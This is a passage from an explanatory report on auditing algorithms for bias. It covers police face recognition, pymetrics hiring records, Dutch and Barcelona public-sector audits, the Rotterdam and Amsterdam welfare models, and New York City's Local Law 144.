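Some critics think that accuracy is the wrong thing to test. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, holds that police face recognition is too dangerous even if it is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). If police already watch some communities more closely than others, software that recognises everyone equally well makes that unequal surveillance more effective.

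South Wales Police officers, for example, can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face in police databases. In 2025, 24% of the people they chose to scan were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the area's population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Ethnic minorities account for 11% of arrests there, so differences in arrest rates would not explain the gap, and arrests partly depend on whom officers choose to stop. Improving the software would not change whom officers choose to scan. These figures come from a small sample of 271 scans.

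The National Physical Laboratory found something similar when it modelled the database searches. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the people the software wrongly ranked first. When the laboratory matched the searches to national arrest figures, their share fell to 9%. It concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the software's bias. But Black women account for only about 1% of those arrests, so the software still wrongly ranked them first far more often than their share of searches would suggest.

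This is a good argument against treating a benchmark result as permission to use a system, but a weaker one against doing the test, because false matches harm people now, however the wider debate about policing turns out. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says police held him for 30 minutes after a live camera misidentified him, and he is suing. The British results also gave critics evidence about how police used the software, as well as about the software itself. After the chiefs reversed their decision, Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the technology, asked whether it was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias.

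The critics are right to worry about what happens after a good result. The Home Office plans to require independent bias tests by law and is also paying to triple the number of vans with live face recognition. In the same announcement, it mentions that the vans' software has been independently tested. A police force that cites such a test should still have to justify where it sends the vans and whom it puts on the watchlist.

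## Auditing records of real decisions

In a *records audit*, auditors analyse decisions that a system has already made about real people. Some systems are hard to audit any other way. The hiring software from pymetrics, for example, scores applicants on how they play online games and never receives their names, races or CVs, so a matched-input test would have nothing to change. But the software can still recommend one group less often than another if the groups tend to play differently.

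Three groups have examined pymetrics' software in detail. The company's own researchers analysed results for about 400,000 candidates. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports on a code inspection that pymetrics paid for. Bommasani and colleagues later obtained the records of 4.2 million applications.

| | The company's researchers | Wilson and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues |
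|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to pymetrics | Employees | Outside auditors whom it funded | Outside researchers with a data agreement |
| Evidence | Results from 60 models, 2019–2020 | Code and documents for seven models, with data for one, 2020 | Results for 1,746 positions, 2018–2022 |
| Question | How large is the average gap? | Does the company's test before launch work as described? | How large is the gap in each position? |
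| Conclusion | No gap that calls for scrutiny | pymetrics "passed" | Adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions tested |

### How the games produce a recommendation

An employer that hires pymetrics first asks at least 50 current employees in a role to play the games. In one game, players pop balloons, which is meant to show how willing they are to take risks. Others measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. pymetrics then trains a model to tell these employees apart from random players in its database.

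Applicants play 12 or 16 games, and the model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 on how closely they resemble the employees. If the score is above 0.5, pymetrics recommends the applicant. It recommended 58% of applicants for an average position. The employer still decides whom to interview, but positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at people the software had not recommended.

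Before launching a model, pymetrics tests it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who have stated their race and gender. If the model's results for this group break the four-fifths rule, pymetrics adjusts the model or abandons it.

### Two examinations that found no problem

The company's researchers studied models built for 26 North American employers. Across these models, the average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates, both compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. All three are well above 0.8, and the researchers concluded that models built to avoid disparate impact do avoid it.

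The ratio for Black candidates averaged 0.93 across models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have fallen below 0.8. Some of that variation was probably chance, because some models had scored few Black candidates. Still, the average doesn't rule out a serious gap for individual jobs.

Wilson and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether pymetrics tested its models in the way it claimed. In the summer of 2020, the company gave them its code and seven completed "notebooks", the files in which its data scientists build and test a model. pymetrics had picked five at random from its recent work. It included a sixth because the client had asked for major changes to the test, and supplied the seventh with all its data.

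The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and that the models did not use race or gender as an input. They also posed as a dishonest employer and supplied distorted employee data, but could not get a biased model past the test. A data scientist could in theory have launched a model without testing it. To prevent this, pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. They were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to its limits.

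The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance. The most important limit was that they checked only the testing done before launch, so they had no results for the people who went on to apply.

The contract's terms were better than those of many paid audits. The money went to Northeastern University as a grant before the auditors delivered their findings, and they could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix the problem. The audit's main weakness was therefore its scope rather than its funding.

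Wilson and colleagues also noted that a model could pass the test and still cause a gap later, because the people in the bias group had applied to many different employers and might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants after launch and replaced any that failed. The auditors considered this a sensible safeguard, but checking it was outside their scope.

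### What the full records showed

Bommasani and colleagues could examine what happened after launch. Their agreement with pymetrics gave the company 30 days to review a draft and remove confidential information, but no power to veto the findings. The records covered 3.4 million people who had applied to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Before analysing them, the researchers removed test models that had never scored a real applicant, along with unscored and duplicate applications. They also separated employers that had mistakenly received the same identification number.

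They first pooled all the applications. pymetrics had recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants, was 0.90. This result agreed with the company's finding that no gap warranted scrutiny.

The result changed when the researchers tested each position separately for adverse impact and corrected for the number of comparisons.

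| Applicants | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

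Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, a quarter of their total, to the 82 positions that had adverse impact on them, although these positions were only a tenth of those tested. One likely reason is that a gap is easier to detect in a position with many applicants.

The 25.9% figure is a share of applications, although the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives it as 26% of Black *applicants*. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was 30.7%.

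It also doesn't mean that a quarter of Black applicants' applications failed because of a racial gap, since many of them succeeded and others would have failed anyway. The researchers estimated that if these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most recommended one, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have succeeded, or about 7.5% and 3.7% of each group's total. These estimates may be somewhat high, because a position is more likely to meet the standard for adverse impact if chance has widened its gap.

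After correction, the researchers found adverse impact on Black applicants in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions. Adverse impact by gender was rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. Black women, a group that Wilson and colleagues had agreed not to test, fared worst of all the groups in this study. Almost 44% of their applications went to positions with adverse impact on them.

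Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about their race, and the company told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of applicants answered when asked. Almost 60% of applicants had no race on record, so much of the missing information probably comes from employers that did not allow the question. The study provides little evidence about those employers, which may differ from the rest.

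The study can't explain why the gaps arose. Smith (2026) reports in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that co-author Sarah Bana suspects behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, someone living in poverty may have good reason to avoid risks that a richer person would take. Bana also points out that pymetrics trains its models on each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse.

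Earlier evidence on the first explanation conflicts. *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019), which relied only on public documents, notes that the company's patent reported no significant differences between ethnic groups in any of the games. Wilson and colleagues, who had the data for one model, compared racial and ethnic groups on each measure of gameplay and found significant differences in 17.5% to 33.4% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test. With thousands of players, some of those differences could be small, but a model that combines dozens of measures can turn small differences into a larger gap.

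### How pooling hides a gap

In a hypothetical example that Stanford HAI uses, a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job. Each job attracts 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 |
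| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

The pooled figures are equal, but the software disadvantages white applicants for the warehouse job and Black applicants for the finance job. The advantage Black applicants have for the warehouse job does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

Bana told Smith that this was "roughly the pattern" in the pymetrics data. The published counts suggest that opposite gaps of this size were rare, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants after correction. It seems more likely that large gaps in some positions were diluted by small gaps in many others, which would affect an audit in much the same way.

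Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any job. Suppose one job has an acceptance rate of 80% for every group and another has a rate of 20%. If 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply for the first job and the rest for the second, while 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for the second and the rest for the first, the pooled rates are 68% and 32%. The pooled impact ratio is 0.47, although the ratio within each job is 1.

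US guidelines on employment discrimination treat each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues call a purely pooled analysis an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of them. They are right that pooled results can't replace separate ones. But analyzing each job separately leaves small samples, and the researchers could not test 974 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. An auditor should therefore publish results both for each position and for groups of similar jobs.

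The company has not publicly answered this criticism, as far as the press coverage shows. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Harver has pointed customers to a different kind of evidence, an audit of the tool by the firm BABL AI under New York City's law on hiring software, described in BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023). According to Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results*, BABL AI concluded that the assessments "meet the required standards for fairness". This need not contradict the 2026 study, since the city's guidance appears to let auditors pool data from several employers.

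pymetrics' researchers had also argued, before the 2026 study, that the fair comparison is with the tests employers would otherwise use. Traditional tests of cognitive ability often produce large racial gaps, so replacing one with pymetrics might help Black applicants overall. Bommasani and colleagues did not compare the software with an alternative for the same jobs, so their study can't rule this out. It also can't show how the software performs today, because the records end a few months after the company changed hands in August 2022.

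### Rejected by every employer

Each applicant had a unique number in the records, so the researchers could follow people from one employer to another. About 84% of applicants had applied to only one position, but more than 500,000 had applied to several. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendations, compared with 4% (about 21 people) of the 522 who applied to ten.

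Some applicants will be rejected everywhere by chance. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the records, and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴). Fewer than 1 in 5,000 people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten.

Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison that accounted for some positions being harder to get than others. Suppose Ana applies to positions X, Y and Z. The researchers compared how often people like Ana were rejected from all three with how often three randomly chosen people would all be rejected if one applied to X, one to Y and one to Z. Whatever number of applications people made, they were rejected from every position more often than in this baseline, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

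One cause is that some employers used the same model. The researchers found 42 models used by more than one employer, and an applicant to two employers with the same model gets the same score from both. Few people were in this position, however. More often, the employers had different models, but pymetrics reused the applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache or a slow computer could therefore be judged on that result by several employers.

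The baseline treats all applicants for a position as equally likely to succeed, so differences in ability would also push the real rate of repeated failure above it, even if employers decided independently. In response to this objection, the researchers point to an experiment that sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies, where the baseline was accurate. For example, it predicted that 57.7% of invented applicants with two applications would get no callback, and 58.2% got none.

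This reply is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no strong and weak candidates to produce repeated rejections. The researchers also had to treat similar résumés with different addresses as one person. The pymetrics records show that rejections cluster on the same people, but they don't show how much less clustering there would be if each employer used a different vendor.

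The researchers also asked whether some people would fail no matter where they applied. Because the software always gives the same score for the same gameplay, they could ask pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. They got results for 939 people. Each was recommended by at least 52 models, so by the software's standards, nobody in the sample was unsuitable for everything.

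In practice, people apply only to jobs that suit their skills and location. The researchers therefore repeated the simulation using only the models that had also scored people who had applied to some of the same jobs. An applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. The people in the records had submitted an average of 1.24 applications.

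No employer could have discovered this by auditing its own hiring, because its records don't show what happened to applicants elsewhere. Ten employers could each recommend applicants from every racial group at the same rate and still all reject the same person. The people rejected by every employer may have no race, sex or age in common, so a comparison between groups could miss them. The vendor, or an auditor with the vendor's records, can link the decisions that different employers made about the same person. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that government agencies use their investigative powers to obtain such records.

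### From a recommendation to a job

Whether these rejections are unjust depends partly on whether the games identify people who would do the job well, which the study did not test. If they don't, many employers using the same vendor are relying on the same arbitrary judgement. If the games do predict performance well, some repeated rejections may be justified, and an employer may have a legal defence for a racial gap. Under US law, adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not by itself make a hiring method illegal. Many of the applications would fall outside US law anyway, since pymetrics screened applicants worldwide and the most common city in the data was London.

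pymetrics showed Wilson and colleagues a confidential presentation of studies on how well the games work, and they urged the company to publish the results. Outsiders can't settle the question from the hiring records alone, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

The researchers also knew which applicants were recommended, but not whom employers interviewed or hired. Some employers divided the recommended applicants into "recommended" and "highly recommended". If they interviewed only the top group, the gap in interviews could differ from the gap in recommendations that the study measured.

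Bana advises employers to let a random selection of applicants past the software and see how they do. Some of these people would have low scores, so their later performance would show whether rejecting people like them was correct. An auditor with those results could check how accurate the games' predictions are for each racial group, as well as the recommendation rates.

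## Auditing the whole process around the model

Screening software handles only one step in hiring. To judge whether the whole process is just, an auditor has to follow people from the first step to the last and find out where members of each group drop out.

### How fair steps can make an unfair process

Suppose women pass each of three hiring steps at 90% of the men's rate. Every step satisfies the four-fifths rule, but women get the job at only 73% of the men's rate. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) shows that, under certain assumptions, unfairness multiplies across steps in this way. One step can also cancel out a correction made at another. If a company interviews more women to make up for an earlier bias, but its managers then hire a smaller share of them, the women may be no better off.

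A process can be unfair even if each step looks fair on its own. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Similarly qualified candidates have similar chances of joining the team. But minority recruits will rarely be promoted if the company almost always pairs them with a more qualified colleague from the majority. It may do this with good intentions, such as giving each of them a mentor. Dwork and colleagues proved that two steps are enough to produce any degree of unfairness, and that an auditor who checks the steps naively can miss it.

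People can also bring back a bias that developers have removed from the software. Vecchione and colleagues cite research on judges who followed a risk tool's sentencing recommendations inconsistently, which may have skewed sentences further by race and age.

### Measuring the loss at each step

The auditor begins by listing every point where someone can drop out of the process, including points before any software runs. For each one, the auditor notes who decides and what record they leave, then counts how many people from each group reach that point and how many continue past it. People who never applied leave no record, so the auditor also has to compare the applicants with an outside population, such as the local workforce.

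Equal success rates for men and women at a late step in hiring can be misleading. If an early screen lets through only the strongest women, those women should do better than the men at interview, so equal success rates there would be a reason to suspect that the interview is biased against women.

Dutch auditors did this kind of count for student grants. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, checked whether students who claimed to live away from their parents really did. A simple algorithm gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents. Officials then reviewed the list of scored students and chose whom to visit at home.

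After press reports of discrimination, DUO commissioned an audit from the foundation Algorithm Audit. The national statistics office supplied the students' origins as group totals, so the auditors never saw any individual's background. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these results for 2014:

| Step | Students with a non-European migration background, compared with students of Dutch origin |
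|---|---|
| The algorithm rates a student as high risk | 2.0 times as likely |
| Officials select a student for a home visit | 6.2 times as likely |
| A student gets a home visit that finds no misuse | 3.0 times as likely |
| DUO upholds a student's objection | Equally likely |

Fixing the algorithm would not have been enough, because among students it had rated as high risk, officials were still 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The work instructions may have caused this disparity, since they excluded student houses from home visits, and officials treated living with relatives as a reason to visit. The audit did not investigate how the bias arose.

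The ratio for fruitless visits is lower than the ratio for selection, which suggests that visits to students with a non-European background found misuse more often. Algorithm Audit warns that the data cannot show whether these students really misused the grant more. DUO had also checked some students at random, but too few to determine this.

The algorithm scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

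### Seven stages at Barcelona's employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell audited the process for *Applied and Filtered* from September 2017 to September 2022, with the agency's cooperation and EU research funding. The records contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

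| Stage | Who or what decides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Employer | Any set procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | Agency | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Analyst | A record of the terms |
| 4. The analyst searches TalentClue | Analyst and platform | The platform's matching rules, and a record of the filters used |
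| 5. TalentClue returns some profiles | Platform | Information on who was left out |
| 6. The analyst makes a shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for including or rejecting people |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on the outcome |

TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. Nobody recorded which filters the analysts used, so the agency could not tell whether they had used these two.

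Overall, men and women seemed to be hired at similar rates. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. But the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions, so the figure for hires is probably incomplete.

As in the pymetrics records, the overall result hid gaps. These appeared when Galdón-Clavell compared how often analysts shortlisted men and women for different kinds of job:

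| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage for the better-paid and full-time jobs. Candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group but also the widest gap between the sexes, with 13.3% of men shortlisted and 10.4% of women.

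Comparing stages helps show where some of the losses occur. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. This drop happened after the TalentClue platform had returned its results, so the analysts' review is a more likely cause than the search, although the order of the results may have influenced the analysts.

The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. That fall alone would have halved the gap to a little over 3 points. The gap narrowed further than that, so women's chances relative to men's improved, but the audit could not establish why.

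### What the Barcelona records leave open

The audit's biggest weakness is that it had no data on candidates' skills, experience or detailed qualifications. If an employer asked for ten years' experience and more men had it, an analyst who treated everyone alike would still have shortlisted more men. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time work, because analysts choose the matches. That seems too strong, since one of the audit's charts refers to the "role applied to".

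Education may explain part of the gap. Analysts shortlisted people with higher education about 40% less often than high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were entry-level. Women were the majority in several of the more educated groups, so passing over overqualified candidates would have hurt women more.

Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 3.5% of cases, compared with 11.9% for men. There were only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, of which ten were shortlisted. At the men's rate, about 34 would have been. A statistical test found that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. But one person can account for many entries, and if a few people account for most of the 285, the evidence is weaker than the test implies.

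The agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but it forwarded Spanish candidates in only about 0.5% of cases. At that rate, 285 entries would lead to one or two referrals on average, and to none nearly a quarter of the time. The agency should investigate how it treats non-binary candidates, but these figures are too weak to show how large their disadvantage is.

It is also unclear how much gender data is missing. The audit reports that 24% of records lack it, but also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would leave less than 4% of entries without it. The two figures may count different things, but the audit does not explain the difference.

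People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but do not appear in the records. They may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. The agency's original registration records should show which explanation is right. A comparison of shortlisting rates could not have revealed their absence, because they had no rate to compare.

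Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matched and ranked candidates, or whether the company had tested it for bias. The auditor therefore could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies require access to this information before they buy such a system. Barcelona Activa could start recording search terms and filters without the vendor's help. If it also let an auditor run a matched-input test on TalentClue, the auditor could begin to separate the platform's effect from the analysts'.

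### Inside Rotterdam's welfare model

Unlike job seekers, who can try another employment service, people who depend on welfare to pay their rent can't realistically refuse to let the government score them, even if a high score brings demands for bank statements or a search of their home.

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 information requests to authorities in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code, and it handed over the model itself when faced with possible court action, according to the newsroom's *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The city refused to release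 the training data, but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts.

With the model and the data, the journalists could run matched-input tests on thousands of realistic profiles. They made two copies of the dataset, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed the threshold for investigation. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed it as people with good Dutch.

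Lighthouse Reports also found that the model would flag a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man. That figure is close to a worst case, because the journalists built the profiles from traits they already knew raised or lowered the score.

Human judgement had influenced the model in two ways. Its 315 inputs included caseworkers' impressions of people, such as comments on their appearance. It had also learned from earlier investigations, some of which began with anonymous tips or targeted a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Like software trained on arrest records, it could have picked up any bias in whom officials chose to check.

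The training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. This shortfall mattered because age had the greatest influence on the score, and younger people scored higher.

The journalists did not know which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could not compare error rates between groups. The city's evaluation found that the model was 50% better at finding violations than random selection. Random checks had found violations, including honest mistakes, in about 21% of cases. A 50% improvement would raise that to roughly 32%, so about two-thirds of the people the model flagged would have done nothing wrong.

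Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model flagged some groups too often, but confirmed that it had not used the code. The city changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021, and said it had found bias it could not remove. It later accepted that the language questions were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but dropping them would not have corrected the skewed selection of past cases used to train the model.

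### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which new welfare applications need investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

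Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of which approved the project. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to remove age and some other inputs, but it still opposed the project and called for it to end in March 2022. It argued that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

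The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. For the original model, that share was 17.7% for people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% for Dutch citizens. Dutch citizens fared worse on the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6% for them and 33.3% for people without Dutch citizenship.

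The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse among people whose applications had not deserved investigation. In a new test on past applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. However, Lighthouse Reports had the city run further tests and found that the correction had widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked for.

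In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. An enforcement employee checked the model's decisions, according to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

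The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though part of it could be chance. For example, if half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would give a z-score of about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

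It is also unclear whether the model did worse than people would have on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with nothing to compare the model with.

The project's manager wanted about a year more to improve the model, but acknowledged that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

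### Repairing the model or abandoning the use

Repairing a model makes sense when auditors know what is wrong with it and have trustworthy outcomes to check the correction against. Rotterdam lacked such outcomes for most of its cases because its records reflected earlier choices about whom to investigate. Amsterdam could re-examine applications for its tests, but its correction still failed with new applicants. A city that repairs a model should therefore test it on current cases before using it to select people for investigation, and should check how it affects groups the repair was not designed to help.

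Stopping a model does not make the process fair. After Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check pilot, it went back to the caseworkers whose bias it had measured, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare system. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called stopping the pilot "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminated but does not think this justified the new one.

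Cities can also choose people for investigation at random, as Rotterdam already did in some cases. By the city's own figures, random checks alone would have found about a third fewer violations per investigation than the model. But no group would have been more likely than another to face an investigation, and the city would have gained unbiased data on how common violations were.

The Participation Council objected to scoring every applicant in order to catch a few, and no correction to the model could have answered that objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, suggested that it instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not claim it. Such a model could also be biased, but the people it flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary offer of help rather than an investigation.

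## Audits required by law

A vendor or employer with something to hide can usually refuse an audit, so some governments have made audits compulsory. New York City was the first place to require them for commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

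### Who needs an audit

The duty falls on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors that build the software. It applies to hiring and promotion for jobs based at least partly in a New York office and for remote jobs attached to one.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer needs an audit if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that gives a software score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight therefore needs no audit, but it would need one if it gave the score slightly more weight.

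The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also excludes software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. A platform that shows a vacancy mostly to men would fall outside the law for the same reason.

Auditors have to test for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that industry lobbying helped shape both this limit and the definition of a tool.

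### What the auditor must calculate

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay its own, so these are contracted audits with the usual conflict of interest.

If a tool selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool scores them, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants, and divides it by the highest scoring rate of any group. The auditor does this for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two.

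The scoring rate can hide a large gap in interview rates if an employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews the top 100 and 80 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

The city's rules also deal with incomplete evidence:

- *Small groups.* The auditor can leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.
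- *Missing data.* The auditor can't infer anyone's race or sex. The summary must give the number of people left out because their group is unknown.
- *Pooled data.* The auditor can combine records from several employers, even if they used the tool for different kinds of job. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own records.
- *Test data.* If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use other data. The city hasn't defined that phrase or set any standards for the substitute data.

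Local Law 144 sets no passing score, and the city's guidance confirms that the law requires no action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In one hypothetical example in the city's rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" puts 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, an impact ratio of 0.33. The groups in the example are tiny, but even with thousands of applicants an employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

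### Reading an audit line by line

The rules include another invented example, which shows employers what a complete summary looks like. The tool screens résumés, and its vendor has supplied records from several employers. These are some of the rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
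| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Hispanic men | 205 | 90 | 43.9% | 0.841 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |
| Sex or race unknown | 250 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

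The table combines records from several employers, so it can't show how the tool works at any one of them. Pooling can also hide gaps in particular jobs, as the pymetrics records showed.

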